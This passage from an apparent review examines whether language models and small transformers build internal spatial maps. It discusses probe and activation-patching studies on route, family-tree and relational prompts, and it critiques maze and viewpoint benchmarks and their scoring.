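Strengthening the correct junction's pattern after every move raised the share of legal trips in the reconstruction test from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, the share of successful detours from 63 to 72 per cent, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. If a lost position were the only cause of the failures, this should have removed most of them, but more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed. Either the repair was incomplete or something besides position was wrong.

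Whether an imperfect map counts as a map depends partly on the definition. Vafa and colleagues say that a model has recovered the world only if, after every possible route, it accepts all the legal continuations and no others, a test that no person would pass for their home town. There is a good case that the random-walk model has a cognitive map as defined here, although it cannot use it reliably. Vafa and colleagues are still right that good performance on ordinary routes is not enough reason to trust such a model with a detour.

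The evidence for an internal map is much weaker in the shortest-path models, where Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the model's current position at fewer than a fifth of junctions. That is far below the 91 per cent from Vafa's probe, but the methods differ. Vafa's probe was fitted to the task, while Beckmann and colleagues compared activations with simple averages and counted only junctions identified at least 90 per cent of the time. Vafa's probe may have combined information about position that the model itself never combines.

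### Longer training

Some of the original failures were due to too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes, compared with one for Vafa and colleagues. With ordinary next-move training, their model scored 0.65 on compression, and 85 per cent of its trips were valid when 75 per cent of moves were random detours.

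They then also trained the model to predict its own next internal state from its current one and the next move. An ordinary transformer can look back at the whole route, so it has little need to keep an up-to-date summary of its position. The added objective encourages it to keep one. Compression rose to 0.71 and valid detour trips to 95 per cent, and the reconstructed map had only scattered, mostly local errors. Training the model to predict several moves ahead also brought valid detours to 95 per cent but left compression at 0.64, so the two measures don't always improve together.

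There has been less progress on the shortest-path data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a model trained on these data handled detours better, but the test replaced only 1 per cent of the moves.

### A city described in sentences

The taxi models learned from complete routes, but people also learn about a city from remarks such as "the library is 100 metres south-east of the park". In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can combine such remarks into one layout. They invented a city 100 kilometres on each side, with roads one kilometre apart in both directions and 1,024 places with code names. Their main model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose model with half a billion parameters.

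In the first stage, the model was trained on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing from one place to another. These covered 80 per cent of all pairs of places and contained no coordinates. On the remaining pairs, its distances were off by 0.11 per cent on average and its bearings by 0.79 per cent. With only 40 per cent of pairs in training, the errors were 2.6 and 5.4 per cent.

The training data included 80 per cent of pairs, so each missing pair has about 650 other places whose relation to both is known. Adding the vector from the first place to any one of these and the vector from there to the second place gives the answer. Bouchekioua and colleagues proposed the same calculation for rats. Still, answers this accurate for about 200,000 pairs must fit a single layout almost perfectly, so the model passes the test of one consistent layout very well in this city.

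Probes could also recover the layout from the model's activations. A nonlinear probe on the activations for a place's name located places it had not been fitted on with an average error of 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 kilometres before training. A linear probe was off by 5 kilometres.

A variant of the experiment shows that a model can answer correctly without such a readable layout. Xia and colleagues trained another copy only on questions and answers, and corrected only its errors in the answers. It was even more accurate, with an error of 0.003 per cent for distances, but the same probe was off by 23 kilometres. Distances between the places' activations barely correlated with distances on the map (0.07, against 0.91 for the first copy). The positions may be stored in a form that the probe can't decode, or the model may work them out only once it has the whole question. Either way,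 a failed probe is not good evidence that a model lacks spatial knowledge.

After some further training on examples, the first copy could also judge whether a place lay inside a given circle or triangle, with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy. It was about as accurate for places that appeared in none of those examples, so it must have used what it had learned from the distances and bearings.

### Where the described city breaks down

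In the second stage, the model read descriptions of the fastest routes between places, naming each road, direction and distance. Xia and colleagues set aside 200 places to test the model on routes it had not read. When the training data included routes linking these places to others, but none between two of the 200, the model gave the exact best route between two of them 84 per cent of the time.

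When the 200 places appeared in no training routes, the model never gave the exact route. It had learned about these places only from the distances and bearings in the first stage, which was enough for its routes to head in roughly the right direction. They implied a starting point about 5 kilometres from the true one and ended about 10 kilometres from the goal, compared with almost 50 kilometres for both in a model without the first stage. The model had only loosely combined what it learned from distances and bearings with what it learned from routes. With a road every kilometre, a 5-kilometre error was far too large for it to name the right road.

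Detours disrupted the model's routes as much as they had in Manhattan. Xia and colleagues took 10,000 routes that the model had got right and changed one step on the fastest road. When they moved the traveller onto a different road, the model's next choice was a valid road 12 per cent of the time, and the routes ended an average of 27 kilometres from the destination. When they changed only the distance travelled along the original road, its next choice was valid 59 per cent of the time.

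The model recovered much better at points where many training routes had turned. Xia and colleagues conclude that its knowledge of the roads is fragmented and local. This is plausible, but given Beckmann's results, the model may instead have known the roads and lost track of its position. On undisturbed routes, a probe could track the model's position to within about 3 kilometres, which is close enough to identify a region of the map but not a junction. Xia and colleagues did not change the activations to test which information the model relies on.

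Larger models did not solve the problem. Versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 7 billion parameters found the best route about 92 per cent of the time instead of 89, but were no better at recovering from a disturbance. Training on different routes is more likely to help. Xia and colleagues used only the fastest ones, so nobody yet knows whether random walks through the described city would help as much as they did for the taxi models in Manhattan.

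## How models store relations stated in a prompt

Xia and colleagues' model learned its city during training, but people more often ask chatbots about information in the prompt, such as a paragraph that describes where the library is. Reading a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any information from the paragraph that the model uses must be in its activations. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) investigated how those activations store relations.

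The experiments used 11 models with published weights from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contains two relations among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." It ends with a question about a relation these imply, such as whether Carol's grandmother is Alice. The model has to answer in one word, without first writing out any reasoning.

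Most of the 14 tasks have nothing to do with physical space. The tasks cover family trees, orderings (who is older, taller or more senior), interactions (one gene activates or represses another) and equivalences (one variable equals another). Three of the orderings are about places, as in "The library is east of the museum", but the places lie along a single line and the prompts give no distances. The results are therefore mainly about how models store relations in general.

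Models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably on most tasks. They did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced ordinary names, so they weren't relying on what they had learned about particular names.

### Splicing two prompts together

Qin and colleagues call their method a mosaic experiment. They record the activations at every layer for each token in the two statements, and do the same for a second prompt. They then build a "mosaic" by replacing some tokens' activations in the first recording with activations from the second, and run the model on a question with the mosaic in place of its normal activations for the statements. The mosaic stays fixed, so the model can't correct it by processing the statements again. Its answers show which relations it can read from the mosaic, without the need for a separate probe.

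In the first experiment, Qin and colleagues used one prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol, and another that read "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." They replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve".

The model might store a relation as a fact about one of the people, so that the activations at "Eve" contain something like "has mother Daisy". If so, it should still answer that Eve's mother is Daisy after the transplant. Or it might store the family structure separately from the names and attach a name to each role. The transplant would then change only the name in the middle role, and the model should answer that Eve's mother is Alice.

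The models answered as if Eve's mother were Alice. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice as Carol's grandmother, so Eve had replaced Beth throughout the family, not just in the first sentence. When asked "Who is Alice's daughter?", Gemma-3-27B, the model Qin and colleagues use for most examples, split its probability between "Beth" and "Eve". This makes sense because the second "Beth" was still in the prompt, and both names now had the same role.

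Word order alone can't explain these answers, because if Eve replaced the first Beth, the words would read "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which doesn't connect Eve with Carol. Qin and colleagues also swapped the activations of Alice and Beth after the model had processed the prompt. In another test, they added spaces before the statements to record each name at the position the other normally occupied. Neither change affected the answers much.

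The separation of names from roles appeared in every model, in every kind of task that the model could do.

### Adding a name to a role

The simplest way to attach a name to a role is to add two lists of numbers:

activations(name, role) ≈ part for the name + part for the role

Suppose each token had only two activations, and these were the sum of a part for the person and a part for her role. If Daisy's part is (5, 1), the grandmother's part is (0, 3) and the granddaughter's part is (3, 1), then Daisy's activations are (5, 4) as a grandmother and (8, 2) as a granddaughter. The difference, (3, −2), doesn't depend on Daisy's part, so adding it to any grandmother's activations should turn them into a granddaughter's. If Alice's part is (2, 0), adding the difference changes her activations from (2, 3) to (5, 1), which is what they would be if she were the granddaughter in the prompt.

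Qin and colleagues measured this difference by putting the same name in the first role in one prompt and the last role in another. In a third prompt, they added the difference to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's. On most tasks, the models answered as if Alice and Carol had changed places.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a similar result for sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. The paper reports that a calculated difference can work in place of activations copied from a second prompt, as we would expect if activations combine words and roles systematically.

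The exceptions in Qin's experiment are all orderings, and the paper's examples are the three tasks about places. Qin suspects that the tokens after each name hold copies of the same information, and that the edit left those copies unchanged. This is plausible, but the additive scheme still has the least support in the tasks closest to physical space.

### Links or coordinates

A model processing "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol" could store the two links separately and combine them only when a question requires it. Qin and colleagues call this retrospective composition. The model could also work out along the way that Carol is two generations below Alice, then just compare their positions when answering a question. They call this prospective composition, and it is the equivalent of path integration for family relations.

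To distinguish the two, they used a second prompt that differs only in the first relation: "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Here, Carol is Alice's sister. They copied the activations for the second relation and for Carol from this prompt into the first one.

If the transplanted activations contain only a link from Beth to Carol, Carol should still be Alice's granddaughter, because that link is the same in both prompts. If they contain Carol's position, she should become Alice's sister. The table gives positions as generations above (+) or below (−) Alice. It also includes a second version of the experiment with the prompts swapped.

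| Source of the activations | Beth | Carol | What Carol should be to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | −1 | −2 | Granddaughter |
| Second prompt | +1 | 0 | Sister |
| First prompt, with Carol from the second | −1 | 0 | Granddaughter by links, sister by positions |
| Second prompt, with Carol from the first | +1 | −2 | Sister by links, granddaughter by positions |

In the version in the third row, the answers generally followed the links, and Qin and colleagues found similar patterns across the tasks and models. One of the other tasks is a particularly fair test because it involves exact age differences. If Alice is one year older than Beth, and Beth is one year older than Carol, a model could easily assign each person a number as it reads. Qin and colleagues don't mention this task as an exception to the patterns they found.

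The tasks about places are a weaker test because they might fail to detect stored positions in a model that has them. If the library is west of the museum and the museum is east of the station, the library could be east or west of the station. The right answer to the altered prompt is therefore "Unknown", which the models do not reliably give in such cases.

The clearest deviations came in the fourth-row version of the family trees. Qin and colleagues show Gemma-3-27B's answers to four questions about the same mosaic. Two answers followed the positions and one followed the links. The fourth question was about Beth and Carol, who are mother and daughter in both prompts, but the transplant still disrupted the answer.

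Positions explain both the first two answers and the trouble with Beth and Carol. Beth is one generation above Alice and Carol is two below, so Beth and Carol are three generations apart and can't be mother and daughter. If the transplanted activations also contained a copy of the link between Alice and Beth, that could explain only the first two answers. Llama-3.1-70B also deviated, in the version in the third row.

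Plots of Llama-3.1-70B's activations fit this mixed picture. At the second "daughter", the activations depended on both relations in the prompt, but at "Carol" they seemed to depend mainly on the latest relation. Both kinds of information may therefore be present. Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which one the model uses for a given question, but they suggest it may depend on some feature of the training data.

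There is good evidence that these models mostly follow links in short prompts. But it comes from prompts with only two links to combine, where working out positions in advance saves very little work. We don't yet know whether models switch to working out positions when a description has twenty places and many possible questions.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes several mechanisms that models use to retrieve which items in a prompt belong together. The balance between these mechanisms depended mainly on the number of items. Text length was not the main cause, because prompts with 3 to 19 items gave much the same results when the researchers padded them to the length of a 20-item prompt. Results from prompts with three names may therefore not carry over to a description of a town, which would usually contain more items.

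### A false memory in one direction

At each layer, a transformer uses each token's activations to calculate two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The keys determine which earlier tokens a later token draws on, and the values are the information it gets from them.

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that stores names and roles separately has to find the role that belongs to the name Beth, follow the link to the mother's role, and retrieve the name that belongs to that role. The first step searches by name, so the keys must contain information about names. The values must contain that information too, because the last step retrieves a name.

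Qin and colleagues tested this by removing information about names from some of the keys and values, replacing them with averages over 100 prompts that had the same relations but different names. The models still answered correctly when information about names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but they failed with the opposite arrangement. The split between earlier and later layers was halfway through the Gemma and Llama models, but it had to be two thirds of the way through the Qwen models.

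They then removed names from more and more of the remaining keys and values. In Gemma-3-27B, about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 per cent of the total, were enough to answer the family questions. At some stages, the discarded keys and values were also enough on their own, so the model stores the same information more than once.

Next, they replaced only the values that supply the name Alice with those for Daisy from another prompt. The model still answered Beth when asked who Alice's daughter was, but it answered Daisy when asked who Beth's mother was. To answer the first question, the model uses Alice's name to find a role and never has to retrieve the name, so the edit had no effect. To answer the second, it has to end by retrieving the name, which the edit had changed.

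No single family tree fits both answers, so the edited model fails the test of one consistent layout. The model may still have a layout, because the edit changed neither the links nor any positions. Someone who knew a town perfectly but always said "the school" when they meant the library would also give contradictory directions. Experimenters who find contradictions should therefore ask about the same relation in both directions to check whether only the naming is wrong.

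Consistent answers are also limited evidence that a model has combined separate relations into one structure. Before the edit, the model's answers fitted one family tree, even though it was mostly following separate links. The statements in the prompt were consistent, so links copied from them would be too. Two links among three people also don't form a loop, so they can't contradict each other. The wormhole maze was informative because its links formed loops that no flat map could contain. A comparable test for a language model would describe a town whose distances and directions conflict, then check whether the answers preserve the conflict or move towards a single compromise.

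The effect depends on the form of the question. A model can answer a yes-or-no question by comparing the roles of the two names, without retrieving a name. To test this form, Qin and colleagues edited the keys that lead from the name Alice to her role. Gemma-3-27B then answered yes to both "Is Beth's mother Daisy?" and "Is Daisy's daughter Beth?", so the false memory worked in both directions. Most of their evidence from other tasks and models comes from this yes-or-no version. The edits gave unexpected results on some tasks, including the east–west and north–south ones, possibly because other keys and values still held the original name.

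### Probes and interventions on spatial tasks

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests spatial relations directly with three sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. The first set is about relative position. In one question, B is to the left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C and E is to the right of D, and the model must say where E is in relation to A. The two sideways steps cancel out, so E is directly behind A. Answering requires combining all four relations, which are given out of order, and some questions have as many as ten.

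The second set gives a starting direction and a series of turns, and the model has to choose the final heading. The third gives a starting position of (0, 0, 0) and instructions to move, such as "Move right by 2 units", or to reflect the position across an axis, and the model has to choose the final coordinates. An and colleagues wrote all three sets in English, Chinese and Arabic. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the models again answered without writing out any reasoning.

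They fitted linear probes to predict the relevant quantity from each layer's activations. The table gives the results for instruction-tuned Qwen in English. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Task | Correct answers | Best R² of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 49% | 0.37 |
| Heading after turns | 28% | about 0 |
| Final coordinates | 62% | 0.40 |

(For coordinates, the text of the paper gives a lower peak of about 0.25, which conflicts with its own detailed results.)

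An R² of 0.37 to 0.40 means the typical error is nearly 0.8 times the spread in the true values. Baumgartner and colleagues' small model, trained only on grids, reached an R² of about 0.93 for its coordinates.

The probe for relative position also predicts only the displacement between the two objects in the question, rather than the whole layout. This displacement is the answer in numerical form. A model could calculate it from separate links once it has the question, as Qin and colleagues' models mostly did, without giving the other objects a position. A better test of a stored layout would be to record the activations before the question and try to predict every object's position from them.

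Llama answered between 0 and 4 per cent of the questions correctly, far below chance, although its probe scores were about as high as Qwen's. The most likely cause of the low accuracy is a problem with the answer format or the scoring. We can therefore infer almost nothing about Llama's spatial ability from its accuracy, and comparing its accuracy with its probe scores is not meaningful either.

In the instruction-tuned Qwen, the probe scores peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply towards the last layer. An and colleagues take this as a sign that the model builds spatial information but only weakly integrates it into its answers. But the last layers have to produce the letter A, B, C or D, and a position has no further use once the model has matched it to an option, so even a perfect map might fade there. The random-walk model trained on grids made almost no mistakes, and its last layers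 also grouped places by their legal moves.

Lepori and colleagues provide better evidence that a model may not use a layout to answer even when the layout can be read from its activations. In another of their experiments, models read a random walk through a grid of words and had to name a word that could come next. They did this reliably when the walk was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens. The grid could be read from their activations equally well in both cases.

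### Changing the spatial information

To test whether Qwen uses the spatial information in its activations, An and colleagues took pairs of coordinate questions that differ in one instruction, such as "move left" instead of "move right". They copied activations from one question into the other at a chosen layer. Qwen's answers shifted towards the answer to the question the activations came from. The shift was strongest for copying at layers 14 to 18 and almost absent in the last layers.

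This shows that the activations in the middle layers affect the answer, but not that the model uses coordinates, because the copied activations may contain anything that differs between the two questions, including whether the instruction was "right" or "left". Beckmann and colleagues' experiment on the Manhattan model was more specific, since it replaced the pattern for one junction with the pattern for another.

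An and colleagues also broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns many thousands of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. Between 3 and 5 per cent of the features responded to spatial properties, such as a compass direction or a range of coordinates. Removing the most important of these lowered accuracy on the coordinate questions by 14.5 per cent, while removing non-spatial features had almost no effect.

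The same operation lowered accuracy on the heading questions by 29 per cent, but that figure is hard to interpret because Qwen's accuracy on them was already close to chance. If the fall is relative, accuracy would drop from 28 per cent to about 20 per cent, which is below chance.

Only 12 to 18 per cent of the features were shared across tasks. An and colleagues contrast this with biological cognitive maps, in which one representation supports many kinds of spatial computation. If the figure is right, it counts against the idea that models can use the same representation for new purposes, because a map learned for one kind of question should help with others.

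There are reasons to doubt the figure, though. Each autoencoder had 114,688 features but learned them from only about 300,000 to 420,000 tokens, or three to four tokens per feature. An and colleagues also trained each task's autoencoders on the layers where that task's probe did best. Autoencoders trained separately on small samples can divide the same information in different ways, so some of the lack of overlap may be due to the method. The tasks also require different information, such as heading or position. A more informative test would use questions about directions, distances and viewpoints within one scene.

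The models also seemed to use partly different features in different languages, although spatial information appeared at similar depths. An and colleagues conclude that similar performance can come from different internal processes, but the doubts about the autoencoders apply here too.

### Why a single relation is easier to find

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes identified the stated relation almost perfectly. This result is much stronger than An's, but the problem is easier because the word "above" is in the sentence, whereas An's model has to combine several relations to get the answer.

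Tehenan and colleagues also tested whether diagonal relations are sums of simpler ones, so that the activations for "above and right" equal those for "above" plus those for "right". After they reduced the activations to a few main components, the sum and the true diagonal were only about 6 degrees apart on average. In the full activations, they were 67 degrees apart. Unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the sum and the diagonal are somewhat related, but the additive pattern describes only a small part of what the model computes.

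They then added the direction for a relation to the model's activations just before it answered where an object was. The answer changed to that relation in 74.3 per cent of 600 trials. The method succeeded every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5 per cent of the time for "behind". A signal that only made a word such as "above" more likely would produce the same successes, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's representation of the object's position changed. One could test this by using the method to place a cup above a lamp in a longer scene, then asking about a third object whose relation to the cup should change as a result.

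These results are compatible with Qin's account. If models store stated relations as separate links, each link should be easy to read from the activations, and relations that depend on several links should be much harder to find before a question requires them.

### A map or a graph?

Qin and colleagues use "cognitive map" broadly, for an internal representation of structure that supports inferences beyond what the learner has experienced, including mental models and schemata. Their title is justified by that definition, because the larger models answer questions about relations that the prompt doesn't state, and do so with names they have never seen in those roles.

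By the definitions used here, they mostly found a cognitive graph. They also describe it as a graph, with abstract roles as nodes and stated relations as links. The models work out the relation between two distant nodes by following the links, much as Warren and colleagues think people do in a maze. The family-tree exceptions are evidence that the models also hold some information about position, so it would be wrong to say that they have no coordinates.

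An and colleagues tested models on tasks where a map would be more useful, but their evidence for one is weaker. They found numbers that correlate moderately with the answer, and activations that influence it. A model could produce either result without storing a layout of the whole scene.

Model size makes the two studies harder to compare. Qin and colleagues found that models generally needed more than 10 billion parameters to make reliable inferences, even with only two links. An and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, on questions with up to ten steps. Their models may have failed because they were too small, and the same questions might reveal a clearer layout in a larger model. Running both sets of experiments on the same large models would help, preferably with two-dimensional scenes.

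### What written reasoning could change

Both studies prevented the models from writing out a chain of thought, which leading models normally do on difficult questions. Qin and colleagues point out that each token of written reasoning produces its own activations, keys and values, and that later tokens can retrieve information from these just as they can from the prompt. A model may therefore restructure its representation as it reasons, which makes it harder to distinguish building a map from using one.

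For example, once a model has written "Carol is Alice's granddaughter", the text states a relation that the model previously had to infer in two steps. Given a description of a town, the model could also write down coordinates for each place. It would then have an explicit map during the conversation, even if it had formed only a graph of links between places while reading the description.

An and colleagues similarly suggest that written reasoning makes up for fragile internal representations by recording the intermediate steps. Neither team tested the idea, but Lepori and colleagues did remove the written reasoning from two Gemini 2.5 models in their experiments with random walks. The larger model, Pro, consistently did worse without it, while Flash sometimes did substantially better.

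The two Gemini models made essentially no mistakes applying a rule when the prompt gave them the layout. When they had to describe the structure behind a random walk, they usually, but not always, recognised a grid of the right size, even though an answer could count as correct without saying which word went where. Their main difficulty was getting from the walk to a usable layout. Written reasoning can help with that step only if the layout it produces is right, because the model relies on that layout, including any misplaced words, for the rest of its answer.

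## Mazes and rooms described in text

In the experiments on stored relations, researchers looked inside models, mostly using prompts that contained only a few names. Other researchers describe a whole maze or house in text and judge the model only by its answers. A model that forms a layout from the description should do about equally well however the description is written, and should be able to answer from a different viewpoint.

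### A baseline from 2024

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPACE, a benchmark adapted from psychologists' tests. In the text version of its large-scale tasks, a model first tours one of ten environments by reading a series of small character grids. Each grid shows a 2.5-metre square around the model's current position, so the model never sees the whole layout at once.

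The short-cut task derives from Tolman's sunburst maze. The tour reaches the goal by detours, and the model must then find a shorter route that the tour did not take. A model that reaches the goal by a path twice as long as necessary scores half a point. GPT-4o averaged 27 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 per cent. In the map-sketching task, the model chooses from four sketches the one with the true positions. Claude was right 52 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 47 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for people and 25 per cent for guessing. But when asked for the direction from one landmark to another, both models scored 29 per cent, while people again scored 67 per cent.

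The models could therefore often recognise the right map without being able to point across it, much like the volunteers in Wilson and Wilson's virtual maze. The low short-cut scores are harder to interpret, because GPT-4o scored only 28 per cent even when retracing the route it had just been shown, which doesn't require a map. In a separate task that displayed an entire maze as text, it reached the goal 22 per cent of the time. These models evidently had trouble moving through a grid of characters at all, which alone could explain why they failed to find short cuts.

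### One maze in two notations

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave the same mazes to four models from 2025 in two notations. They generated 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9, with the start and goal in opposite corners, and asked for the shortest route. Here is a smaller maze as a drawing, where S is the start, E the end and # a wall:

```
S . . #
# # . #
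. . . .
. # # E
```

The other notation lists every pair of connected squares, in no particular order. Each square has a column number and a row number, counted from 0 at the top left:

(2,1)–(2,2), (0,0)–(1,0), (3,2)–(3,3), (0,2)–(0,3), (1,0)–(2,0), (2,2)–(3,2), (1,2)–(2,2), (2,0)–(2,1), (0,2)–(1,2). Start (0,0), end (3,3).

Both versions describe the same ten open squares, and the shortest route in both is two steps right, two down, one right and one down. The list contains enough information to make the drawing, and vice versa. An internal map should be the same for both versions because it records where the squares are. If a model does much better with one notation, it may be working directly on the text without forming a map.

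The table shows the share of correct routes on 5×5 mazes. For the chain-of-thought columns, Li and colleagues told the model to work through the maze step by step before answering.

| Model | List | List, chain of thought | Drawing | Drawing, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 86% | 34% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 78% | 0% | 26% |
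| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 16% | 30% |

With chain of thought, Gemini scored 86 per cent on mazes given as lists and 34 per cent on mazes given as drawings. On 7×7 mazes, its score fell from 80 to 16 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods tied to one notation and lack a robust model of the maze.

A model could get the high scores without a map, because the list gives every legal step and the model can search it link by link. The search would work just as well if random names replaced the coordinates, so it needs only a cognitive graph. This fits the evidence that models mostly store relations from a prompt as separate links. In the drawing, the model first has to work out which squares touch, and a square directly below another comes a whole row later in the text. Some of the failures may therefore have happened while the model was reading the maze, before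 it could form any layout.

The test itself may also be flawed. With chain of thought, scores range from 30 to 86 per cent on lists, but only from 26 to 34 per cent on drawings, and from 10 to 14 per cent on 9×9 drawings. Four models from different companies are unlikely to score so similarly by chance. One possible cause is that the lists put the column first, while the drawings have numbered rows, so a model that put the row first would have a correct route marked wrong. The sample drawing in the paper also has an end square that is completely walled in, so no route reaches it. The drawing may only illustrate the format, but any test maze with the same fault would have been impossible to solve.

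The scoring also required an exact match with the reference route, although the mazes contain loops and can have several routes. This may have lowered GPT-5-mini's score. In another experiment, it correctly answered every question about which of two squares was closer along the paths of 5×5 mazes. It must have been able to find short routes, so its 30 per cent on the route task probably reflects how it wrote its answers or how they were marked.

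Claude Haiku's jump from 0 to 78 per cent is also hard to interpret. Haiku scored 74 per cent when the prompt asked for the route first and an explanation afterwards, even though an explanation given after the route can't help the model find it. Gemini and DeepSeek did about as well with this prompt as with chain of thought. The most likely reason is that the request for an explanation led the models to reason before answering. The plain prompt may also have produced answers in the wrong format, since Haiku scored 28 per cent with it on 6×6 mazes but 0 per cent on smaller ones.

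### Does work on one question help with the next?

Someone with a map of a maze can use it to answer several questions. To test whether models do the same, Li and colleagues put four true-or-false questions about path distances into one prompt and made the fourth identical to the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini mostly repeated their working in nearly the same words. DeepSeek gave much shorter answers the second time, and Haiku sometimes referred to its previous analysis.

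If the model repeats its working in a second answer, that is weak evidence that it lacks an internal map, because the prompt asked for an explanation with every answer. A short second answer is equally weak evidence that it has a map, since the model can copy the conclusion from its earlier answer.

DeepSeek answered the first question correctly in 50 per cent of the 5×5 mazes, and the identical fourth question in 84 per cent. It must therefore have changed its answer in at least a third of the mazes, which would not happen if it were reading both answers off one stable layout. The answer format may explain the change. The model had to write "True" or "False" before its explanation, so it had no written working when it answered the first question, but it did by the time it reached the fourth. If this is the reason, the model did carry work over from earlier questions, in the form of text.

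GPT-5-mini's score on 9×9 mazes fell instead, from 70 per cent on the first question to 42 per cent when it was asked the same question later. Haiku's scores were close to chance on average and identical both times at every maze size, as they would be if it repeated its first answer.

A second test has three questions about the corners and the centre. Li and colleagues expected the first two answers to help with the third. The first question compares the top-left corner's distance to the centre with its distance to the top-right corner. The second compares the bottom-right corner's distance to the centre with its distance to the bottom-left corner. The third is whether the top-right corner is closer to the bottom-left corner or to the centre.

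Neither distance in the third question appears in the first two. The earlier distances give at most an upper limit, for example by going from the top-right corner to the centre through the top-left corner. Even someone with a perfect map would have to trace new routes, so the models' usually starting again is weak evidence about whether they had one. For all four models, accuracy on the third question was within 3 percentage points of the average for the first two.

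A technical problem may also have affected GPT-5-mini's results in this test. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent on 5×5 mazes to 4 per cent on 9×9 mazes, even though guessing would score about 50 per cent on true-or-false questions. Most of its answers on the large mazes were probably missing or unreadable. Li and colleagues note that their evidence is behavioural and that a model may encode a maze's structure without using it consistently.

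### Rooms seen from another viewpoint

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested the change of viewpoint more directly. Its benchmark, MentalMap, describes 100 computer-generated houses in eight languages and has six levels of questions. The table gives the English scores of three of the thirteen models tested, averaged over prompts with and without chain of thought.

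| Level | What the model has to do | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recall facts about single objects | 89% | 81% | 87% |
| 1 | Relate an object to something nearby | 83% | 99% | 88% |
| 2 | Combine information about several objects | 52% | 43% | 49% |
| 3 | Change viewpoint or convert directions | 26% | 29% | 15% |
| 4 | Update the scene after events | 57% | 71% | 56% |
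| 5 | Write out the scene as a graph | 71% | 88% | 96% |

Problems at level 3 typically require converting between a person's own directions and directions in the house as a whole. For example, if someone faces east and the sink is on their left, the sink is to the north. This test of independence from viewpoint produced the lowest scores for all three models. Pan and colleagues describe a universal cliff at this level, reporting that every model that could recall at least 40 per cent of the simple facts in a language scored less than half as well on viewpoint. Their tables contain at least two exceptions, Llama-3.1-8B in Korean and Gemma-2-9B in German, but the pattern holds in nearly all the other cases.

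However, the fall starts before the viewpoint changes. Gemma-3-27B loses 56 points between levels 1 and 2, where it only has to combine several objects, and another 14 at level 3. Changing viewpoint is clearly hard for these models, but much of the difficulty seems to come from combining separate statements.

The recovery at level 5 is also less impressive than it looks. The graph records only which object is in or on which piece of furniture, not distances or directions, so a model can get it right without knowing where the furniture is. Level 5 is also the only level that gives partial credit.

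Poor spatial ability alone can't explain some of the viewpoint scores. GPT-4o got 2 per cent of the English rotation questions right and several other models got none, though guessing among eight directions would yield about 12 per cent. The models may have interpreted the rotation differently from the way it was scored, or given answers in a form the scorer didn't accept.

A yes-or-no task at the same level has a different flaw. SmolLM2, the smallest model, got 100 per cent in Arabic and Thai and at most 2 per cent in every other language. It probably repeated one answer within each language, and the correct answer was probably always the same too. Pan and colleagues recalculated the results without this task, and the scores fell by only 3 points on average, so the task did not create the cliff.

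Chain of thought helped some models and harmed others. It raised DeepSeek's English viewpoint score from 10 to 43 per cent but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 points. At level 5, most models did worse because the reasoning interfered with the strict output format. With Mistral-7B, the share of readable graphs fell from 70 to 7 per cent.

### People and languages

Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to native speakers, at least three for each language. The participants read the same text as the models, could not take notes and could skip questions. They scored 0 per cent on viewpoint questions in all eight languages, and between 35 and 45 per cent on questions about updating the scene. Pan and colleagues therefore argue that the sharp drop in scores comes from the use of text, which overloads working memory in both people and models.

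The human result is weak support for this. The sample deliberately favoured harder questions, and skipped questions counted as wrong. The sample also included the yes-or-no task, where guesses should sometimes have been right, so a score of exactly zero suggests that people skipped most of the viewpoint questions or that the scorer rejected their answers. In SPACE, people got 75 per cent on a text version of a perspective-taking test. A limit on human memory also wouldn't explain the models' errors, because a model has access to every word of the description while it answers.

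Averaged over nine models and all the levels, scores were about 10 points lower in Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in English, 20 points lower in Thai and 25 points lower in Arabic. Pan and colleagues chose the languages partly because their speakers usually describe locations in different ways. English speakers tend to use their own left and right, while speakers of some other languages prefer compass directions or the sides of an object. These habits could affect a model's spatial reasoning.

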